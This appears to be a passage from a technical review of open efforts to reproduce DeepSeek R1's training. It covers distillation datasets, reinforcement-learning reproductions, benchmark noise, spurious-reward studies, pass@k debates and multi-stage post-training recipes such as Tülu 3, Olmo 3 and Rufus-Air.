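- **Question filters.** Selecting questions by difficulty, as rated by a language model, or by the length of a model's answers worked better than the filters commonly used for pretraining data.
- **Repeated answers.** Sampling several answers to each question made a source at least 16 times larger, and the added data improved scores considerably.

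OpenThoughts limited the number of sources for each subject but still trained on math, code and science together, so its finding about variety is consistent with the Tülu team's argument for mixing datasets. Its result on answer filters fits Self-Instruct, which also worked despite many faulty answers.

Guha and colleagues then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The table compares the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, with its predecessors and with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, all as the OpenThoughts team measured them:

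| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 33.2 |

At this size, more data helped a lot. The same 7-billion-parameter model also did better when trained on the new dataset than on those of LIMO or s1.1, a version of s1 with answers from R1. The lead over DeepSeek's model on AIME 2025 is good evidence because the team did not look at that test while designing the dataset.

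The 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond is doubtful. DeepSeek reported 49.1 for its own model on this test, and Hugging Face's *Open R1* code repository lists 50.5 from an independent run. Against those figures, OpenThinker3-7B leads by only 3 to 5 points.

The earlier OpenThinker2-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled model on the usual benchmarks.

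### Reinforcement learning from a base model

TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was the cheapest test of R1-Zero's method. The team trained small Qwen2.5 base models to solve Countdown, a number puzzle. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, for example, a model might write 25 + 3 × 7, which a program can check instantly. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations and check them, while the smallest, with half a billion parameters, only guessed.

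The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented TinyZero as a copy of R1. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, had claimed only to have "reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game". TinyZero showed that the learning process works on a small model and a single puzzle, but it was not a general reasoning model.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attempted a much larger reproduction. The group, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 math and reasoning problems. They excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program could not grade them reliably. They also excluded problems that a model solved almost always or never.

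Their method was simpler than DeepSeek's. They rewarded only correct answers, not format, because the base model quickly picked up the tags by itself. They used plain PPO with no KL penalty and set $\lambda$ to 1, as Ahmadian and colleagues had recommended for RLHF. DeepSeek's own comparison supports setting $\lambda$ to 1, since PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting of 0.95 but almost as well at 1.

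After 1,100 steps, Hu and colleagues collected about 13,000 problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained it on those for another 100 steps. The finished model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's run on the same base model in AIME 2024 (48.1 versus 47.0), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They released the code, settings, data and weights.

Open-Reasoner-Zero emphasizes that its run needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each step used 8,192 sampled answers, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's run. In total, Open-Reasoner-Zero generated about 9.8 million answers and DeepSeek a little over 5 million, so the smaller number of steps does not mean that the run took less compute.

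Most of these projects used Qwen2.5, which may have made the method look easier than it is. An early one, *7B Model and 8K Examples* (2025), applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B without SFT or a reward model. The same group's follow-up, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), covers ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 24 or 32 billion parameters. Accuracy improved for most of them, but the Qwen2.5 models could already follow instructions and reconsider their answers before reinforcement learning, and some other models gave longer answers without checking themselves more. DeepSeek's results also varied with the base model. Its early runs on a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, although Qwen2-Math-7B later improved. Other researchers have since questioned how much of the gain on Qwen models comes from the reward.

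DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on about 40,000 math problems raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 29% to 43%, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. The team first limited answers to 8,000 tokens and later raised the limit to 24,000, which kept the cost to about $4,500. The result shows that reinforcement learning can improve a small distilled model cheaply, but it provides little evidence about R1-Zero, because the starting model had already learned long reasoning from R1.

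For more than a year, nearly all published work of this kind used models far smaller than R1-Zero. In July 2026, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described a training run on a base model with a trillion parameters. The team, from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, found that this model learned from fewer samples and scored higher than one with 104 billion parameters.

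A straightforward run had some of R1-Zero's faults, including reasoning that was repetitive and hard to read. DeepSeek had used human annotators to help correct this. Tang and colleagues instead took the shortest correct answer from several samples, told the model to delete redundant parts, and fine-tuned the base model on the result before continuing with reinforcement learning. The finished model did about as well as leading models on seven math benchmarks.

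### Hugging Face's Open R1

Hugging Face began Open R1 within days of DeepSeek's release, to build what it called the missing pieces of R1's pipeline. The plan had three steps:

1. Recreate the distilled models by collecting a large set of R1's answers.
2. Recreate the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, probably with new large datasets for math, reasoning and code.
3. Take a base model through SFT and reinforcement learning in several stages, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

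The project published 220,000 math solutions from R1 in February 2025 and 100,000 solutions to programming problems in March. In May it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked solutions in math, code and science, and used it to train OpenR1-Distill-7B. The model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, 52.8 on GPQA Diamond and 39.4 on LiveCodeBench, slightly above DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on all three, but it scored lower on MATH-500, with 89.0 against 93.5. Hugging Face declared the first step complete.

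The repository's news log stops there and has no entry for completing the second or third step. The project released a GRPO training script and programs that reward code for passing tests, but it did not present a model comparable to R1-Zero or R1.

Hugging Face also checked DeepSeek's reported results by rerunning four benchmarks on all six distilled models. Its scores were within about one to three standard deviations of DeepSeek's. The largest differences were on AIME 2024, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 in Hugging Face's run and 70.0 in DeepSeek's. That test has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek had not said how many answers per problem it averaged for each benchmark.

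### Which parts of R1 were reproduced

Open groups reproduced the distilled models most completely, matching their performance at 7 and 32 billion parameters and publishing the training data. But this work trains models on answers from R1 or QwQ-32B and does not recreate the training that taught those two models to reason. The best of the small models, OpenThinker3-7B, depends on QwQ-32B, whose training data is private.

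R1-Zero's method has been reproduced at 32 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both beat DeepSeek's score on the same base model and released their data and code. But that score was 31 points below R1-Zero's, and distillation had already produced much higher scores at the same size. Ring-Zero extends the method beyond R1-Zero's scale, though this required a company's trillion-parameter base model.

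None of these projects repeated R1's full four-stage training on a model of comparable size. The stages after R1-Zero made R1 useful for ordinary requests, and they depend on data DeepSeek withheld: the rewritten examples it trained on first, the 800,000-example SFT set and the preference data for its reward models.

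## How reported gains are tested

Much of the evidence about reproductions of R1 comes from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. On such a small test, chance can produce differences as large as the gains many papers report. Since 2025, several groups have tested which gains are real by rerunning published models, replacing the rewards with random numbers, and checking whether models had memorized test questions.

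### Sampling error on a 30-problem test

AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model's true solve rate is $p$, its score on $N$ problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 50% on 30 problems, this is 9.1 points, so about a third of such scores would differ from the true rate by more than 9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard error at the same score is 2.2 points.

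Part of the error in a benchmark score comes from the model's random sampling of answers, and part comes from the choice of problems. Averaging over many runs removes only the first part. A model that always solves the same 15 problems on a 30-problem test scores 50% on every run, but might score 40% or 60% on another year's test. The choice of problems matters less when two models are compared on the same test, because both are given the same hard problems. Even so, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 1.1-point lead over DeepSeek's run on AIME 2024 amounts to a third of one problem, which is too small to show which method is better.

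### Rerunning published models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores depend on the conditions of the test. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. Other conditions mattered too:

- Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points.
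- Running the same model on five computing clusters gave AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart.
- Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6 but changed another's from 22.2 to 17.7.
- A low limit on answer length cut off reasoning and lowered scores, as did leaving out the chat format a model was trained on.

The team then retested published models on identical hardware and software, with the best sampling settings for each model. The table shows scores before and after each project's training, averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500:

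| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 1.5B | RL on a distilled model | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 | 84.9 → 84.1 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RL on a distilled model | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | RL on a math base model | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL on a general base model | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
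| OpenThinker 7B | SFT on R1's answers | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their models. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the tests, Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024 was smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. DeepScaleR's gain was three times its standard error, but its score was 37% rather than the 43% its developers had announced. Of the retested models trained with reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, only DeepScaleR clearly improved on every test.

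Reinforcement learning improved base models, but usually by less than Alibaba's instruction tuning had. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception, beating Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on five of the six benchmarks. Oat-Zero, from the team behind Dr. GRPO, gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

SFT on reasoning examples gave the most dependable gains, but the comparison favors SFT because its examples came from much stronger models, while the models trained with reinforcement learning learned only from their own answers. The study shows that many published recipes did not work as reported. It covered small models and mostly small training budgets, so it does not show what larger runs can achieve.

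### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked how much of RLVR's benefit depends on the reward being right. They trained models with GRPO on DeepScaleR's math problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The table shows the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percentage points:

| An answer earns the reward if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
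| It is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| It matches the model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| It matches a common wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A virtual coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| It contains a boxed result, right or wrong | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Training a Qwen model with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the MATH-500 gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards carry no information about mathematics. Random rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models often got worse with spurious ones. Two published methods, one that rewards the model's majority answer and one that trains on a single example, also helped Qwen models much more consistently than models from other families.

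Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 70.8% on MATH-500. Part of that gain came from a low starting score, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% before training when they used better settings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting one worked example in the prompt, without any training, raised the same model from 51.0% to 75.4%, which is higher than the score with random rewards.

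Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same fault, understated baseline scores, in most of seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. In several, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when tested properly. Low baselines cannot explain all the reported gains, since training on one example still beat prompting with one example. Nor do they explain why random rewards change a model in any consistent direction.

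### Three explanations of spurious gains

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues traced the departure from this balance to clipping, which limits how far training moves a token's probability from its value when the model generated it. If that value was 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Below 0.68, clipping removes updates that would lower the probability further but keeps those that would raise it. The reverse would happen above 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. Training therefore favors tokens that were already likely, which reinforces the model's existing behavior.

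Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a habit of writing Python code to solve problems, although it could not run the code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers, and 61% of those were right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%. Without any training, forcing the model to begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same method lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in a Llama model that did not have this habit.

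When the team switched off clipping, the steady gain from random rewards disappeared, though scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance. Rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores when answers containing code received no reward, so writing code was not the only useful habit.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that training was strengthening the recall of memorized test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench questions from May 2025, published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

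This is strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. To test whether contamination explains the spurious gains, the team generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

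The arithmetic test is less decisive than Wu and colleagues suggest, because novelty is not its only difference from MATH-500. Its problems are all calculations, so a habit that helps with word problems may not help there. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers. Their explanation also includes the clip, which they think makes memorized answers more probable, so the first two accounts are partly compatible.

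*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a third view: the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and models that are already strong gain from random rewards whatever their family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The training problems in its experiments probably did not overlap with Qwen's training data, but Qwen could still have memorized the test questions.

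Later experiments make any single cause unlikely. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also improved a Llama model that almost never wrote code, on two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were math problems. When the prompts were ordinary chat requests from WildChat, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another set of competition problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), in contrast, traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clip settings and models.

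A gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that a new method's reward taught the model anything. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

If random rewards can bring out what a model already does, perhaps correct ones do little more. To study this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. For a model that solves the problem with probability $p$ on each try, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, $p$ is unknown, so researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

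$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 1 of 16 sampled answers is correct, a random selection of 8 includes it half the time, so the estimated pass@8 is 50%. Putting $p = 1/16$ into the simpler formula $1 - (1 - p)^8$ gives only 40%, because that method underestimates pass@k on average.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

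In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR had higher pass@$k$ than their starting models at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. This happened in math, programming and problems with images, and DAPO's model showed the same result. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

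A base model given many tries might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Programs that pass every test are even harder to produce by luck. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$, the number of tries allowed per problem.

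Much of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A model that needs 256 tries is useful only when something can pick out the correct answer, as a test suite can for code. For most users, raising a success rate from 1% to 90% is a new ability, whatever pass@256 was before. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent decline in pass@$k$ for $k$ up to 10, which fits Yue's results because the curves cross at larger $k$.

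### Longer training and results from 2026

Nvidia's work on prolonged training, ProRL, challenged Yue's conclusion by training longer and on more kinds of problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, using about 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic and instruction-following. Whenever progress stalled, the team replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in math, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't settle the dispute, because pass@1 also rises when a model only becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve. But *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes to extended training an increase in the share of generated reasoning tasks that a model could solve at all.

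Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything new. RLVR typically samples 8 answers per problem. If only one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

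The team then trained only on problems where all 8 sampled answers were wrong. Under plain GRPO a model learns nothing from such groups, but here each wrong answer scored −1, so training could make it less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made solvable some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number that the base model had solved were no longer solved.

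Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small image classifier whose early training they controlled. Reinforcement learning on common classes reduced the range of images it could classify. Training on rare classes widened the range at first, then narrowed it as the model forgot the common ones. They suggest that this reconciles the two sides, because forgetting hides a model's gains on hard problems in subjects it knows well, but the model has little to forget in unfamiliar subjects.

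The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but after SFT on the same questions it only made solutions the model could already produce more likely.

Large gains in pass@1 can come from changing only a few tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base to generate answers to 120 AIME problems, substituting the trained model's token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

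In tasks with many steps, small changes of this kind can add up to behavior the base model almost never shows. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that act and see the result before acting again. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as $k$ grew, even though their individual actions were no better on average. They were better at recovering from mistakes, and after a deliberate error they chose the better next action about two thirds of the time. Their lead shrank or vanished when they were allowed only a few turns.

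Yue's finding therefore holds for many standard runs on single-answer problems, but not for reinforcement learning in general. Models trained on problems they could not yet solve, on unfamiliar tasks or over many turns have outperformed their base models at the values of $k$ tested.

### Public leaderboards

Public votes avoid the problem of memorized answers, but developers can still choose which version of a model voters see. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked high on Chatbot Arena. Voters had seen an experimental version tuned for conversation, but Meta released the weights of a different version. The released version ranked far lower when the site tested it.

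*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Singh and colleagues published later that month, counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the release. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from chance. If 27 equally good variants each receive a noisy score, the highest will be about two standard errors too high on average. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. This data helps developers fit their models to voters' tastes, including a preference for long answers. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and denied that the site was unfair.

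### Practices that make results more reliable

Developers can search their post-training data for long word sequences that also occur in test questions, and delete the matches. This misses reworded questions and cannot remove what a base model learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data are private, researchers can use Wu's test with incomplete questions, or test the model on questions written or generated after its release.

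Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They also advise tuning the sampling settings for each model, including the baseline, and publishing the code, prompts and outputs. Chandak and colleagues ask for the trained weights too, so that others can check the scores. Using more questions also helps. Verma describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

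A method also needs testing on several families of base models. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still warn against relying on one default choice of model, because Qwen models can improve greatly with random rewards. Training with random rewards is a useful control, because it measures how much a model gains when the reward contains no information.

Finally, developers can leave some tests out of every decision about data and settings, as the OpenThoughts team did with AIME 2025.

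## Complete open recipes, stage by stage

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, such as the loss, the reward or the source of the answers. To build a usable model, a group also has to order the stages, choose data for each one and keep later stages from undoing the gains of earlier ones. Four open projects from November 2024 to October 2026 show how groups combined these decisions. In 2026, several companies adopted a different design, in which a single student model learns from many specialist models.

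### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Lambert and colleagues first chose the skills they wanted the models to have, including factual knowledge, math and safety, and picked tests for each. They then gathered 23.3 million prompts, most of them from one synthetic math collection, and used 939,344 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The team checked the origin and license of every dataset by hand. They rejected ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their chats used for training, and used WildChat instead. They also found test questions in several popular datasets, including the code collection Evol CodeAlpaca, and cleaned those datasets before using them.

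To fill gaps, the team had GPT-4o write new problems. Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for thousands of problems, so each request included a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, from a set of about 250,000. GPT-4o also solved the math problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. This produced about 220,000 math examples and 35,000 programming examples.

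To set the proportions of the SFT data, Lambert and colleagues trained models on math alone to see how high the math scores could go, then adjusted the general mixture until its math scores came closer to that level. They next used DPO on 354,192 preference pairs, made by comparing answers from the SFT model and other models to the same prompts, and finished with RLVR.

At 405 billion parameters, the average over ten tests was 77.5 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after RLVR. Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model scored 79.0. But one of the ten tests, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for about nine tenths of the DPO stage's gain and three quarters of the final lead over Meta's model. Its score rose from 30.4 to 49.8 during DPO.

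These ten are development tests, which the team used to choose data and settings, so the scores may be too favorable to Tülu 3. To measure this effect, the team set aside other tests for every skill except safety and did not look at their results while building the models. The held-out tests include GPQA for knowledge, BigCodeBench for programming and a new version of IFEval with unfamiliar kinds of instructions.

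### Olmo 3

The pretraining data of Llama 3.1 are private, so nobody can check what Tülu 3's base model had already seen. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, removed this limit by training their own base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of every stage. The Allen Institute team then post-trained the base models in three ways:

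- **Think** writes out long reasoning before it answers.
- **Instruct** answers directly and can call tools such as a search engine.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO and goes straight from the 7-billion-parameter base model to reinforcement learning.

SFT for the Think models used about 2.3 million examples. Most of the prompts came from earlier open projects, including OpenThoughts, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated much of the reasoning. To choose the mixture, the team started with a fixed set of 100,000 examples and tested each source separately by adding up to 100,000 examples from it. Nearly every source helped on at least one test, so the final mixture included some of each.

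For DPO, the team paired answers by Qwen3 32B with much worse ones by Qwen3 0.6B, following the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the good answers alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems within 32 tries than the SFT model, so DPO had done more than make the model more consistent.

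The last stage used 104,869 prompts in math, code, instruction-following and general chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds, and a language model scored the chat responses. The algorithm was GRPO with several fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with DPO added between them. The table tracks the 32-billion-parameter Think model, with Alibaba's Qwen3 for comparison. IFBench tests whether models follow precise instructions of kinds that IFEval does not cover.

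| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

For Olmo 3.1, the team extended the reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, which took three more weeks. The team stopped for lack of compute while some scores were still rising. Targeted training contributed much to the model's 30-point lead over Qwen3 on IFBench, because the training prompts included rules from IFBench's companion training set. The longer run also erased the entire gain from DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

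Training on one kind of problem made this sort of loss worse. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. With the full mixture, IFEval scores improved about as much and AlpacaEval scores held up. The model earned less reward in each subject than when trained on that subject alone, but it scored at least as well on the tests. The team suspects that mixing makes it harder to over-optimize any single reward.

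The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT version instead of the base model, which raised its average by 3.3 points without making its answers noticeably longer. To build the preference data, the team first replaced the older models in Tülu 3's method with stronger ones. Scores did not improve, because the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

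The team also dropped chat pairs in which one answer was more than 100 tokens longer than the other. This lowered math scores after DPO, but the final 7-billion-parameter model was better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues think a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each answer during training.

RL-Zero addresses the doubts about Qwen models and random rewards. The team removed training problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests, which outsiders cannot do for Qwen. The math version came close to DAPO's AIME scores with a much smaller model and about a tenth of the training steps. However, the base model's late pretraining data already included written-out reasoning, so RL-Zero does not show that reinforcement learning can create reasoning in a model that was not trained on it.

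The first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, from the start of pretraining to the last test, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took nine of those days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. The additional training for Olmo 3.1 would cost about $226,000 at the same price. These figures exclude the research on smaller models that produced the recipe.

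### Rufus-Air and its two siblings

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have three training stages after the base model. Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, has eight. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Two other groups had post-trained the same base: its maker Z.ai, which released GLM-4.5-Air, and the company Prime Intellect, which released INTELLECT-3. Differences among the three models must therefore come from post-training or from the way they were tested. Chang and colleagues tested all three with the same software:

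| Test | What it measures | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition math | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| IFBench | Precise instructions | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| MultiChallenge | Instructions over several turns | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
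| Tau2 Telecom | Customer service with tools | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

The three recipes led to similar results on math and science. The leads over GLM-4.5-Air on AIME and GPQA are too small to mean much, since two runs of Amazon's SFT model on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points. The large differences are in instruction-following and tool use, and Amazon devoted four of its eight stages to these skills.

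Some of Rufus-Air's lead on tool tests may come from the testing conditions. Amazon ran the customer-service and coding tests in the same software it had used to train Rufus-Air, and the other two models had not trained in it. In the customer-service tests, another model plays the customer, and changing only that model moved one score by up to 23.7 points. Because the comparison covers whole recipes, the lead could also come from Amazon having newer public data than Z.ai, rather than from a better order of stages.

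**Supervised fine-tuning.** The SFT data consist of 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, one of which may not be used commercially. Amazon hired no annotators and generated no new answers for this stage, but many of the existing answers were written by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. In later stages, GPT-OSS helped select problems, and Qwen models wrote instructions and graded search answers.

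Chang and colleagues looked for test questions by matching sequences of eight words, and found 26 copied math or science problems. They also searched for examples with similar meaning, checked the results by hand, and found 42 more, most of them AIME 2024 problems that had been copied or lightly reformatted. In all, the team removed 4,187 examples.

SFT was the largest measured use of compute, at about 13 days on 512 H200 GPUs, or 160,000 GPU-hours. Much of this was unnecessary, because test scores stopped improving during the first of three passes through the data. The team continued from a version saved just past the halfway point. Before any reinforcement learning, this version beat GLM-4.5-Air by 24 points on IFBench and 3.5 on AIME 2026, but trailed it by 5.7 on GPQA.

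The table gives one target test for each of the seven reinforcement learning stages. "Before" means the score of the model from the previous stage.

| Stage | Prompts or tasks | GPUs | Target test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 121,161 | 64 | GPQA Diamond | 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding | 29,405 | 256 | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction-following | about 27,000 | 64 | MultiChallenge | 31.1 → 55.8 |
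| General agent | about 2,000 | 128 | Tau2 Retail | 74.0 → 83.8 |
| Coding agent | about 4,000 | 128 | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 → 67.8 |
| Search agent | about 2,200 | 128 | BrowseComp | 34.2 → 37.2 |
| Preferences (RLHF) | 75,815 | 72 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 → 53.0 |

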